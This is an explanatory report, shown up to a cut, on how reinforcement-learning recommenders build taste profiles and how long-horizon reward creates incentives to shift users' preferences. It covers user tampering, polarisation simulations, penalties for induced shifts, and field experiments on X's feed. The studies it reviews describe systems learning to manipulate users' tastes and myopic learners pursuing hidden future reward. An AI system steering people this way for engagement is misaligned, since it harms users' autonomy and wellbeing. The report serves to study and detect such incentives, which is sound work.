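# Reinforcement-learning recommenders and the difficulty of correcting a shifted taste profile

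## How does a recommender form a picture of someone's taste?

A recommender system is software that picks which few items each person sees from a catalogue too large to browse, such as the next video on YouTube, the posts in a social feed or the rows of series on a streaming service's home screen. Most of these systems record what people click, watch and like, predict what each person will click, watch or like next, and show the items with the best predictions. Several large platforms have also trained parts of their recommenders by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program takes actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its choices to earn more. The reward is usually engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, watch time and likes.

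Ruth, a fictional viewer, joined a streaming app last winter with no strong preferences. She watched a crime series that the app had put at the top of her screen, then another, and by spring she was watching little else. Now she is tired of crime and wants documentaries, but the app keeps recommending crime series.

Ruth's taste is what she likes or would choose, and the app never observes it directly. Her profile is the app's estimate of that taste, built from her recorded behaviour and any wishes she has stated. Her feed is the set of items the app shows her. People who complain about "the algorithm" tend to confuse the three, which matters because fixing one can leave the others unchanged.

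Ruth's taste, her profile and her feed can each change without the others. Her taste has already shifted from crime series to documentaries, but her profile has not. If she watches documentaries for two weeks and the profile catches up, her feed may still be mostly crime, because the service has few documentaries or an early filtering stage lets few of them through. The feed can also change on its own, as when the app promotes a nature series to everyone for a week, Ruth ignores it, and the crime series return. Her taste can also stay the same while the profile and feed change. She might clear her history and get a screen full of documentaries, but still search for detective shows because a winter of crime series changed what she enjoys.

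The gap between profile and taste exists even when nothing has shifted. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, imagine two students who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos. Alice is more likely to read an article on federal politics, but the system cannot predict this because its records of the two are identical. On a live platform, the error can run in one direction. A Stanford-led study, summarised in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), found that X's "For You" feed treats outrage as interest and shows users more content that provokes it.

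### From one evening's viewing to the next day's screen

A recommender starts with recorded behaviour. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, lists its system's inputs in unusual detail. For each of a person's 20 most recent interactions, OneRec takes in the video, its author, tags and length, the time of the interaction, how long the person played the video, and labels such as like, follow, comment and dislike. A second list holds 256 videos with high engagement. A third covers up to 100,000 past videos, which the system condenses by grouping similar ones and using one video to represent each group. The system also uses age and gender. Most of this is implicit signal, behaviour from which the system infers liking or disliking, while the dislike button is an explicit signal, a deliberate statement by the user. At a hundred videos a day, the longest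 list would reach back almost three years, which is one reason a profile can lag behind a change in someone's taste.

Next the system turns the record into numbers. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, describe how YouTube did it. Each user is a vector (a list of numbers), and so is each video; engineers call such vectors embeddings. After each video, a neural network computes the new user vector from the old one and the video's own vector:

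$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_{a_t})$$

The update leaves out recommendations that received no reward. On such a system, scrolling past a crime series would not change Ruth's vector.

To choose a video, the YouTube system multiplies the user's vector $s$ with each video's vector $v_a$, number by number, adds up the products to get a score, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{s^\top v_a}}{\sum_{a'} e^{s^\top v_{a'}}}$$

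In a simplified example, each vector has two numbers, one for crime and one for documentary. (Real embeddings are far longer, and their entries have no such labels.) If Ruth's vector is (3, 1), a pure crime series (1, 0) scores 3 and a pure documentary (0, 1) scores 1. If those are the only two options, the formula gives crime a probability of 88% and the documentary 12%. If a fortnight of documentaries shifts her vector substantially, to (3, 2), crime still gets 73%, so her feed changes less than her profile.

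No large recommender can score every item carefully for each request. Kuaishou's catalogue runs to billions of videos, and its recommender receives more than 400,000 requests a second, with under half a second to answer each. Recommenders therefore usually work in stages. A fast retrieval step selects a limited set of candidates, in YouTube's case by searching for the videos whose vectors best match the user's, and a ranking model that uses more computation per item then orders them. X (2026) says its own system, Phoenix, retrieves candidates from millions of items, then ranks a smaller set by predicted engagement. According to documentation X updated in May 2026, the candidates come both from accounts a person follows and from accounts they don't. The ranking model can order only the items that retrieval has selected. If every title near Ruth's vector is a crime series, it will rank only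 crime series, even if it would have scored a documentary highly.

Ranking is easiest to examine at X, because the company has published code. *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, from the newsletter codepointer, traces how the ranker predicts the probabilities of 18 actions for each post and combines them with one further measure in a weighted sum. Four of the weights are negative, so a post loses points if it is likely to make someone block its author. Other code lowers the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, and of an author's later posts so that one person cannot fill the screen. Twitter's 2023 release also contained a weighted formula over predicted reactions, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed to the high weight on predicted negative feedback. The inputs have changed more than the formula.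 PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* quotes the 2026 documentation as saying that X removed every hand-engineered feature, so the model now works out relevance from a person's history of likes, replies and shares.

Ruth then sees a list and plays something, or doesn't, and her response joins the record. This closes the loop, but the record is biased because it holds responses only to items that some earlier version of the system showed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the numbers from a small simulation of this problem by Chen and colleagues. Ten items have rewards from 1 to 10, and the old system shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. A new system that learns naively from that log chooses items in proportion to reward times past exposure. It therefore favours items with middling rewards, and it shows the best item (10 × 1) exactly as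 often as the worst (1 × 10).

The remedy is to weight each logged choice by the new system's probability of making it divided by the old system's. With this correction, the simulated learner finds the best item. But reweighting can't help with items missing from the log. If the app never showed Ruth a documentary, the system needs exploration, which means showing her items of uncertain appeal to learn whether she likes them.

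### Reinforcement learning in the same terms

Chen and colleagues set up recommendation as a reinforcement-learning problem in nearly the same way as Kasirzadeh and Evans. The state $s_t$ is the system's record of Ruth at step $t$, which in YouTube's case is her vector. The action $a_t$ is the item or list it shows her. The reward $r_t$ is a number the system computes from engagement, such as minutes watched. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action. The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the rule the system uses to choose the next items based on its record of her; the probability formula above is one example. The discount factor $\gamma$, here a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one.

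The state in this scheme is Ruth's profile. It doesn't include her taste, which is a hidden cause of what she does next, so Kasirzadeh and Evans add a separate variable for taste to their model.

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

If $\gamma$ is 0, every term after the first is zero and the system is myopic, maximising engagement with the next recommendation only. A long-horizon system has $\gamma$ close to 1 and maximises engagement summed over many future recommendations.

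The myopic and long-horizon systems can recommend different things to Ruth. Suppose that if she is shown a crime episode, she will watch for one hour tonight but, because she is tiring of the genre, only half an hour on each of the next four evenings. If she is shown a documentary, she will watch for 0.6 hours tonight and 0.8 hours on each of the next four evenings. The myopic system shows crime because it leads to more viewing tonight. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted totals are about 2.5 hours for crime and 3.1 for the documentary, so the long-horizon system shows the documentary. It would switch to crime if $\gamma$ fell below roughly 0.6.

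Planning ahead serves her in this example, and *RecoMind* (2025) supports it more generally, arguing that optimising for the short term can produce repetitive and narrow content. But the formula counts only engagement, so it would have kept her on crime if crime had produced more engagement over the five evenings. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that standard engagement metrics put no value on a change in the user's preferences, so a system could overwrite them entirely and still score well as long as the user stayed engaged. They argue that long-horizon training creates an incentive to do so.

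### Which feeds are known to use it

A company can train a recommender with reinforcement learning without adding up future rewards. The disclosures are easy to misread on this point.

A YouTube recommender from 2018 used REINFORCE, an older algorithm that goes through logged recommendations and raises the probability of each in proportion to the discounted sum of the rewards that followed it. Chen and colleagues ran it in production, with millions of videos to choose from, and tested it in live experiments. It was one part of YouTube's recommender system, a candidate generator that performed the retrieval step described above, and it learned partly from the logs of other recommenders that its builders did not control. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes an agent that also maximises a discounted return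 and has to learn from trajectories that another policy collected.

Kuaishou has published the most in the past two years. Its OneRec system merges retrieval and ranking into a single model that generates recommendations directly, somewhat as a language model generates text. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) describes OneRec as replacing the old staged design. In mid-2025 the replacement covered about a quarter of requests in Kuaishou's main short-video apps and all requests in its local-services business.

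In its reinforcement-learning step, OneRec generates 512 videos for each of a random 1% of users. A separate reward model, trained on clicks, likes, viewing and other responses, scores each video. Training then raises the probability of videos that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. Each score concerns one user and one video, and no term covers what the user does afterwards. In this report's terms, OneRec is therefore a myopic system trained by reinforcement learning.

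Its successor, described in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), takes its reward from real viewing. The system compares how long someone played a video with how long the same person played others of similar length. The top quarter of videos in each training batch get a reward of +1, any video on which the viewer pressed "dislike" gets −1, and the rest get 0. A crime clip that Ruth swiped away after two seconds would therefore get 0 in this step, unless she also pressed "dislike". Kuaishou says that rules of this sort link short-term to long-term returns, and that directly optimising long-term value is a goal the model does not yet meet.

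In a one-week test, V2 increased time spent in the main app by 0.47% compared with the first version. Kuaishou considers a 0.1% increase significant. When V2 handled every request in a smaller test group, likes, comments and similar responses rose more sharply, but views of new videos without a track record fell by 45% in the main app. The report calls this trend concerning.

Kuaishou's later public work extends the method but does not obviously lengthen the horizon. *OneMall* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the ranking model's output as the reward for retrieval in the company's shopping service, which has over 400 million daily users. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) trains on watch time as a continuous quantity instead of a yes-or-no label, and reports a small gain in an accuracy measure, from 0.1999 to 0.2031.

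Other companies pursue long-term results differently. Netflix's *GenRec* (2026) estimates how strongly each short-term response correlates with long-term satisfaction and gives the more strongly correlated responses more weight in ordinary training. Its developers chose this over full reinforcement learning because it is simpler, more stable and cheaper. Spotify came closer to the long-horizon idea in a 2023 project described in *Impatient Bandits* (2025). The project started with a general reinforcement-learning model and reduced it to two predictions: the chance that a listener tries an item and the strength of the listening habit that would follow. Several parts of the app were using the simplified model when the paper appeared.

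According to X's published code and documentation, its ranker predicts how a user will respond to each post and adds up the predictions. This makes it an engagement predictor rather than a reinforcement-learning policy trained on future reward.

Little public information exists about Meta's use of reinforcement learning in its recommenders. Carroll and colleagues name Meta and YouTube as leaders in the field, and Kasirzadeh and Evans write that Facebook has begun to integrate such recommenders. Neither statement specifies the feed, the share of traffic or the time horizon, and both are at least three years old. There seems to be no public account of how much of Facebook's or Instagram's feed uses reinforcement learning in 2026, whether YouTube's REINFORCE policy or a successor still supplies candidates, or what discount factor any of these companies now uses. The clearest public examples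 of feeds that optimise over a long horizon are YouTube's and Spotify's, and both descriptions are years out of date.

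## Would a system that plans ahead shift a user's taste and keep it there?

A long-horizon system can gain by changing Ruth's taste whenever the new taste would bring in enough extra engagement to outweigh any lost while changing it. This is possible because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. Carroll and colleagues give two reasons: a catalogue may hold more items for one taste than for another, and a person with a strong liking may engage more than a person with mild interests. Predictability matters too. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that a recommender scored on predicting clicks can do better by predicting more accurately or by changing its users until their clicks are easier to predict. They call any change that an algorithm causes in its own input data auto-induced distributional shift, which includes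 induced preference shifts.

Companies are trying to build recommenders that plan ahead. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports significant gains in engagement and retention from long-running online tests. Retention data are sparse and arrive late, so the method trains on signals from the interactions that soon follow a recommendation. Spotify's model in *Impatient Bandits* is meant to foster listening habits, which are close to induced preference shifts. A listener who has found a show she loves is unlikely to object, though.

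### When moving a user pays

Suppose Ruth has got away from crime and now clicks on 50% of the documentaries the app shows her. If the app showed her ten crime items in a row, she would click on only 30% of them, but by the end her old taste would be back and she would click on 60% of crime items from then on. (The rates are invented, and each click earns a reward of 1.) If the system stays with documentaries, its expected discounted total is

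$$\frac{0.5}{1-\gamma}$$

and if it lures her back to crime, the total is

$$0.3 \cdot \frac{1-\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma} + 0.6 \cdot \frac{\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma}$$

The second total is larger when $\gamma^{10} > 2/3$, which means a discount factor above about 0.960. The system loses two clicks over the ten crime items and afterwards gains only a tenth of a click per item, so showing them increases the total only if rewards far in the future still count for a lot.

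Now suppose that Ruth is still watching crime and clicks on 60% of it. She would click on only 30% of ten documentaries in a row, but they would broaden her taste, and she would then click on 70% of a mixed feed. Moving her away from crime earns the system more discounted clicks when $0.3 + 0.4\gamma^{10} > 0.6$, which requires $\gamma^{10} > 0.75$, or a discount factor above about 0.972. The threshold is a little higher than before because she would be expected to click three fewer times during the ten documentaries than if she kept watching crime.

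In general, let the current taste earn $a$ clicks per item, the $n$ items of the transition earn $c$, and the new taste earn $b$, with $c$ below both of the others. Moving the user pays when

$$\gamma^{n} > \frac{a-c}{b-c}$$

If $b$ is no higher than $a$, no discount factor is high enough. As in the earlier five-evening example, planning ahead can keep Ruth's taste on crime or shift it away from crime, depending on which taste earns more reward.

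Both calculations leave out the risk that she quits the app while it is showing her things she doesn't want. At a discount factor of 0.99, both moves are worthwhile if she is certain to stay. But if the chance that she leaves for good during the ten crime items is more than about 13%, luring her back is no longer worthwhile. For the ten documentaries, the limit is about 10%.

They also assume that the system knows how much reward the new taste would bring, which in practice it has to learn by exploring. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) argues that temporarily promoting a neglected category can raise engagement even after the promotion ends, because the system has learned from the responses. In that case, the profile has come to reflect a taste the user already had.

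### How a system can act on a taste it never observes

The system has no record of Ruth's taste, so it may seem odd that it could learn to change it. Kasirzadeh and Evans explain how with a causal diagram. The intended route to reward runs from a recommendation to recorded behaviour, such as a click, and from there to the reward. A second route runs through taste:

$$A_x \to \theta_{x+1} \to S_{x+2} \to R_{x+1}$$

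$A_x$ is the recommendation at step $x$, $\theta_{x+1}$ is the user's taste afterwards, $S_{x+2}$ is the record after the next recommendation, and $R_{x+1}$ is the reward for that next recommendation. Reward from either route counts in training. If showing Ruth ten crime items makes her click more often later, training can favour showing them even if the system has no representation of what happened to her. Reward from the second route comes at least one recommendation later, so a myopic system should give it no weight.

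Kasirzadeh and Evans call it "user tampering" when a system influences users this way to gain later reward. Tampering is "learnable" if the system can affect the user's taste and doing so would raise its expected reward. A system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect taste.

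Most recommenders that plan ahead probably meet the first condition for some users. The second is much harder to establish, because nobody can retrain YouTube's recommender in a world where videos don't change people. The definition also applies whether or not the user is harmed. A system that showed Ruth ten documentaries because they would broaden her taste would be exploiting user tampering just as much as one that steered her back to watching crime.

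### A simulated recommender that polarises its users

To find out whether an ordinary algorithm would take such an opportunity, Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation with political posts, treating opinions and tastes as interchangeable. The recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The user's taste consists of three click probabilities, one for each kind of source. There are five user types, from "strong left" to "strong right". A strong left user, for example, starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance for each of the others.

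Taste changes according to one rule. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum chance of 0.75. The same happens in reverse to right-wing users. The rule deliberately simplifies research reporting that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

The recommender learned by tabular Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the total future reward it expects from each action in each state. Its state held only how many posts from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked on. The discount factor was 0.999, so the thirtieth click counted for about 97% of the first. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose this method over the neural-network version common in industry because it provably converges on the best policy, whereas a neural network might settle on a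 harmless policy even if a tampering one earned more. (Strictly, the guarantee covers problems in which the state holds everything relevant, and here the user's taste is hidden.)

They then ran the learned policy 10,000 times with each user type. For left-wing users, it showed centrist and left-wing posts in roughly the first quarter, and the responses revealed the user's type. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, although few of them got clicks. In the second half it went back to left-wing posts, which the user was now more likely to click on. The pattern for right-wing users was the same, with left and right swapped.

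The middle phase can gain the system more clicks than it loses. Showing a strong-left user eight right-wing posts instead of eight left-wing ones loses about 2.4 clicks. If the right-wing posts raised the user's click rate on left-wing posts from 0.4 to the maximum of 0.75, the last 15 recommendations would bring in about 5.25 extra clicks.

The exception was the centrist user, to whom the polarisation rule doesn't apply. There the policy followed the user's initial taste, which is good evidence that the detour through opposing posts was a response to the rule and not something the algorithm does in general. The same three phases also appeared with four kinds of user that were not included in the recommender's training.

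Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the policy with a crude baseline that recommends at random for the first third of the run and then recommends only the source that has done best. The baseline earned similar reward, yet retraining repeatedly produced the tampering policy. They take this as a sign that a system may tamper even where a safer policy would do nearly as well. However, about three of the baseline's ten random posts would come from the opposing source, so the baseline also polarises users a little by accident, and some of its reward may come from that.

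The result depends heavily on the rule for how taste changes. Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), used a richer model in which posts close to a user's beliefs pull the user towards them, opposing posts push the user away, and users who see too much that they dislike may leave. A deep Q-learning system (Q-learning with a neural network), rewarded for every click, moved beliefs little on average but gathered users into a few clusters. Its click rate was 0.60, compared with 0.61 for a simple baseline, and it lost 15% of its users, while the baseline lost 20%.

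The likely reason is that in Sparr's model the chance of a click depends on how close a post is to the user's beliefs, and almost any belief has posts close to it. No belief yields much more reward than another, so the recommender has little to gain from shifting a user's beliefs. It's also possible that the network failed to learn a higher-reward policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans avoided this method because of that risk.

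When Sparr changed the reward so that only clicks on far-left and far-right posts counted, the system drove users to the two extremes, with a click rate of 0.59. A version that counted only clicks on moderate posts drew users towards the middle, with a click rate of 0.51. So the simulated users could be moved, but the ordinary click reward gave the system little incentive to move them.

### Measuring the shift and penalising it

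Carroll and colleagues asked how a company could detect such a shift before releasing a new recommender, and whether it could train the system to avoid one. Their simulation represents a user's taste and each item as directions on a circle. An item's value to the user is the cosine of the angle between the item's direction and the user's taste. A perfect match is worth 1, an item at a right angle to the user's taste is worth 0, and an item in the opposite direction is worth −1.

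At each step, the system fills the feed with a mixture of items centred on some direction, and the user picks one. Users mostly pick items that suit them, with some randomness that depends on where their taste lies on the circle. They choose most consistently when their taste is at 270°, with a second, weaker peak of consistency at 80°. Consistent users are easier to satisfy, so both points act as attractors, and the system earns more reward at 270°. The users all start near 130°.

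The simulated users' tastes shift because they adapt to what they expect to see. In the model, which comes from economics, people drift towards preferences that will be convenient to hold given what is likely to be on offer. The simulated users expect future feeds to be an exaggerated version of the current one. If the feed fills up with crime content, they expect more of it, and liking it becomes convenient.

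Tastes can change for reasons other than the recommender, so Carroll and colleagues used the change that would have happened under a random feed as a baseline. They call this the "natural" preference shift, though it is an approximation because a random feed also influences people. In the simulation, users with a random feed drifted towards 80°. A long-horizon system with a discount factor of 0.99 drove them to the opposite attractor, 270°, and a myopic system pushed them the same way but less strongly.

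The experiment scores the items that users picked in three ways: by the user's taste at the time, which is the engagement score, by the taste the user started with, and by the taste the user would have had with a random feed. The penalised systems train on the sum of all three scores with equal weight:

$$\hat{r}_t(u_t) + \hat{r}_t(u_0) + \hat{r}_t(u_t^{\text{random}})$$

Here $u_t$ is the user's current taste, $u_0$ the initial taste, $u_t^{\text{random}}$ the taste under a random feed, and $\hat{r}_t$ the value of the chosen item by that taste. The system loses reward if the items it leads people to suit only the taste that it has created. These are the totals, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs:

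| System | Score by current taste (engagement) | Score by initial taste | Score by taste under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, planning ahead raised engagement by 31% over the myopic system, but the items users ended up choosing had no net value when judged by their initial tastes. For example, a user whose taste has moved from 130° to 270° may be delighted with an item at 270°, but its value under the old taste is the cosine of 140°, or about −0.77.

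The penalty raised the long-horizon system's score by initial taste from −0.08 to 6.21. It also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a fall of about 30% that left the system below the unpenalised myopic one, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. A company that tracks tenths of a percent, as Kuaishou does, would be unlikely to accept a loss near that size.

The penalised long-horizon system also led people to items that fitted their initial taste better than their current one. That could be a problem for Ruth, because if the system took her winter of crime as the starting point, the penalty would work against the change she now wants. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody should want a recommender that tries to keep tastes fixed, which is partly why they added the random-feed score. The scores can't be used to decide whether the initial taste deserves any special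 authority.

All the figures in the table assume full knowledge of how the simulated users' tastes change, which no real company has. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained a neural network to infer tastes from only past feeds and choices, using 7,500 short simulated histories. When they trained the penalised long-horizon system with this network in place of the users, it still scored 5.61 measured against the users' true initial tastes, while an unpenalised system trained the same way scored −1.24.

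The network was less reliable at estimating scores. It overestimated the score of the unpenalised long-horizon system from the table, giving it 1.28 by initial taste when the true score was −0.08. It did rank the systems correctly, so a company using this method might be able to tell which of two recommenders shifts taste more without knowing how large either shift is. The company would also have to assume in advance how people choose among the items on their screen, because the network can't infer taste from clicks otherwise.

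Carroll and colleagues say they chose the setup so that a system trained by reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to shift users' tastes, and that real settings may differ. The experiment shows that this incentive can produce a large shift when one taste yields much more reward and users' tastes are easy to change. It does not measure how often real platforms meet those conditions.

### Drift without planning

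Making the recommender myopic does not necessarily keep it from shifting people's taste. The unpenalised myopic system in the table also moved people away from their initial taste, even though it had no incentive to do so.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) shows how a feedback loop alone can have this effect. The simulated user has a level of interest in each of 100 items, and the system shows five at a time. The user is more likely to click on items that interest them more. For a typical reinforcing item, clicking slightly raises the user's interest in it, and not clicking lowers that interest by the same amount. Some items are more reinforcing than others.

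One of the recommenders tested, the Oracle, knows the user's current interests exactly and always shows the top five items. It never plans ahead, yet the feed and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items. Two standard learning algorithms that mix in some exploration produced the same narrowing more slowly. A recommender that picked items at random also shifted the user's interests over time, but much more slowly than the others.

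The fastest drift came from a recommender called the Optimal Oracle, which ignores current interest and shows the most reinforcing items. In this model, that strategy maximises both long-term engagement and the speed of drift. Planning speeds up drift that would happen anyway. Adding a little randomness to the ordinary Oracle also sped up the drift, because it uncovered more strongly reinforcing items than the five the Oracle had started with. Larger amounts of randomness slowed the drift, as did continued exploration combined with a steady supply of new items.

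The extremes in this model come from an assumption that interest can grow without limit. An interest of 5 already means a 99% chance of a click, but an item that the system showed at all 5,000 steps could in principle reach 50. People do get bored, as Ruth has with crime. Jiang and colleagues also analyse a simpler rule that allows for this, in which interest $\mu$ changes each time the system shows the item:

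$$\mu_{t+1} = (1+k)\mu_t + b$$

If $k$ is positive, interest typically runs away exponentially. If $k$ is between −2 and 0, it settles at $-b/k$ however often the item appears. With $b = 0.2$ and $k = -0.1$, each showing adds 0.2 and removes a tenth of the existing interest, so interest levels off at 2. The recommender can be identical in both cases, so whether a loop runs away depends on the user's psychology as well as the algorithm.

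A second difficulty with the myopic fix is that a system built to ignore future reward can still end up pursuing it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if some behaviour would raise reward, and revealed if the training method can detect it. Setting the discount factor to 0 is supposed to keep the incentive hidden. They tested this with a game in which the selfish move gains half a point now and loses a whole point in the next round. A myopic learner should always make the selfish move, and a plain REINFORCE learner almost always did.

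That changed when they added population-based training, a common way to tune learning systems. It runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often gave up points now for points later, although each was still myopic. Those that happened to do so did better overall, so the selection step copied them.

Some myopic learners went wrong without any selection. In three of five runs, a Q-learning system with a discount factor of 0 settled into making the investing move 80–90% of the time. This happened because its consecutive moves were correlated. When a learner that keeps repeating one move invests, it has usually invested in the previous round too, so it receives the payoff from the earlier move and credits it to the current one.

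Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news recommender, a small network that predicts which type of article a user will click on. They programmed the simulation so that showing an article always raises interest in its topic, and users who dislike the top article come back less often. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. This extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Moving the learners between separate groups of users, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, had largely solved the problem in the earlier game but did not work well for the news recommender.

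A company that has never trained a long-horizon system could also select for taste shifts. If it runs two myopic recommenders for a month and keeps the one with better retention, it is selecting on long-term results, and the winner may be the one that moved people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. Krueger and colleagues did not test this, and a month-long comparison of two systems is a far weaker form of selection than theirs. Still, a discount factor of 0 in the code does not by itself rule out such selection.

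### Whether the new taste lasts

In most of these models, a shifted taste stays shifted because no rule reverses it. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's model, polarised users can never become less polarised. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, a user's interest in an item stays the same while the system isn't showing it. By contrast, the users in Carroll and colleagues' simulation adjust their taste at every step to the feed they expect, so a different feed could shift it again.

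*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) presents a model in which a shifted opinion can recover. Each user has an innate opinion, and recommendations can pull their current opinion away from it. A user who passively follows the feed can end up with a lasting change. A user who gradually uses the platform less drifts back to their innate opinion, but only by eventually giving up the platform. A user can also take a middle course by limiting how far their opinion may drift and clicking at a moderate rate within that limit.

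Recovery of this kind would weaken the incentive to shift people's tastes. In the first calculation about Ruth, the app gives up two clicks to restore her taste for crime and then gains a tenth of a click per item. Even without discounting, the restored taste would have to last for more than 20 items for the app to gain more clicks than it gave up.

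## Do recommenders change or narrow real people's tastes?

In a simulation, a researcher can look up a user's taste because the program stores it as a number. With real people, researchers have to infer taste from choices or survey answers, and choices depend on the feed as well as on taste. Suppose crime makes up a share $m$ of someone's feed, and they play a fraction $p_c$ of the crime series they see and a fraction $p_d$ of the documentaries. Crime's share of their viewing is then

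$$w = \frac{m\,p_c}{m\,p_c + (1-m)\,p_d}$$

The same viewing record can result from the recommender or from self-selection (the viewer's own choice of what to watch). Suppose a service offers crime and one other genre. If a viewer's feed is 80% crime and they play both genres at the same rate, they will watch 80% crime because of the recommender. A viewer whose feed is evenly split will also watch 80% crime if they are four times as likely to play a crime title as one from the other genre, but the cause is then self-selection.

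Assigning feeds at random solves part of this problem, because the groups start with the same mix of tastes. But a group with more crime in its feed will watch more crime even if nobody's taste has changed. To detect an induced preference shift, researchers would also have to offer both groups the same menu afterwards and see whether they choose differently. Field experiments seldom include that step, so they usually measure what the feed showed or what people watched, not whether their tastes changed.

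### Switching X's feed algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran a seven-week experiment on X without the company's involvement (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). X let users choose between a "For you" feed, which an algorithm selects and orders, and a "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it. The final sample was 4,965 active users in the United States. Before the experiment, about 3,760 had been using the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and about 1,200 the chronological one. About 85% said afterwards that they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

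The experiment therefore tested the effects of switching the algorithm on for people who had not been using it and switching it off for people who had. If the algorithm influenced people only while it was running, the two effects should be roughly equal and opposite. The table gives both effects in standard deviations, compared with people who stayed on their existing feed.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
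|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Index of all attitudes to policies and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Following conservative accounts | +0.17 | +0.01 |

The effects of switching the algorithmic feed on are all statistically significant except the one on partisanship, which is zero, while none of the effects of switching it off is significant. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations is small but visible in the raw answers. Among people who began on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who moved to the algorithmic feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. The effects seem to come from Republicans and Independents, with Democrats'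 views largely unchanged.

The switching-off comparison had three times as many participants as the switching-on comparison, so a small sample can't explain why it found no reversal. Based on the published p-value, a reversal of more than about 0.03 standard deviations on the attitude index is unlikely, which is a quarter of the effect of switching on. The asymmetry is less certain for engagement, where the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

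Gauthier and colleagues think people follow new accounts while the algorithm is on and keep following them once it is off. To see what the algorithm promotes, they used a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each kind of feed for several hundred participants. The share of conservative posts was 2.9 percentage points higher in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological feed, the share from political activists was 5.9 points higher, and the share from news organisations was 15.5 points lower. The researchers also collected lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Among those who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of people who switched the algorithm on ended up following at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't.

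They then looked at participants' chronological feeds, which depend only on whom a person follows. Posts from conservative accounts were 9.0 percentage points more common in these feeds for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who never had it (the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5). Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on this measure.

I would expect this to account for much of the asymmetry, but the experiment doesn't prove it.

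Nobody in the study switched the algorithm on and later off, so Gauthier and colleagues inferred that the effect persists by comparing two different groups of people. Those on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and they were older and more likely to use X for hard news. The results held after the sample was reweighted to even out such differences, but the researchers accept that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still contribute. Because the comparison is between groups, it also doesn't establish that the people who followed new accounts were the ones whose views changed.

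The experiment measured the feed directly, as well as the list of followed accounts, which is part of the profile because it stores what the user has asked for. Political opinions are related to taste but are not the same thing. If the explanation is right, the influence outlasted the algorithm, but posts from the new accounts were still arriving every day. The equivalent for Ruth would be a dozen crime series saved to her list, which would keep appearing after the app stopped recommending crime. Clearing the list might be enough to end the effect. The X experiment doesn't show whether a shifted taste would survive without further exposure.

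### Twenty-three minutes of slanted video

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues recruited 8,883 people for four experiments on a site they had built to resemble YouTube. The site used real YouTube videos and recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to four times. A balanced version of the site offered two videos from each side of the debate. A slanted version offered three that agreed with the video just watched and one that disagreed. The average session lasted 23 minutes. Participants answered questions about their policy views roughly a week before the session and again immediately afterwards.

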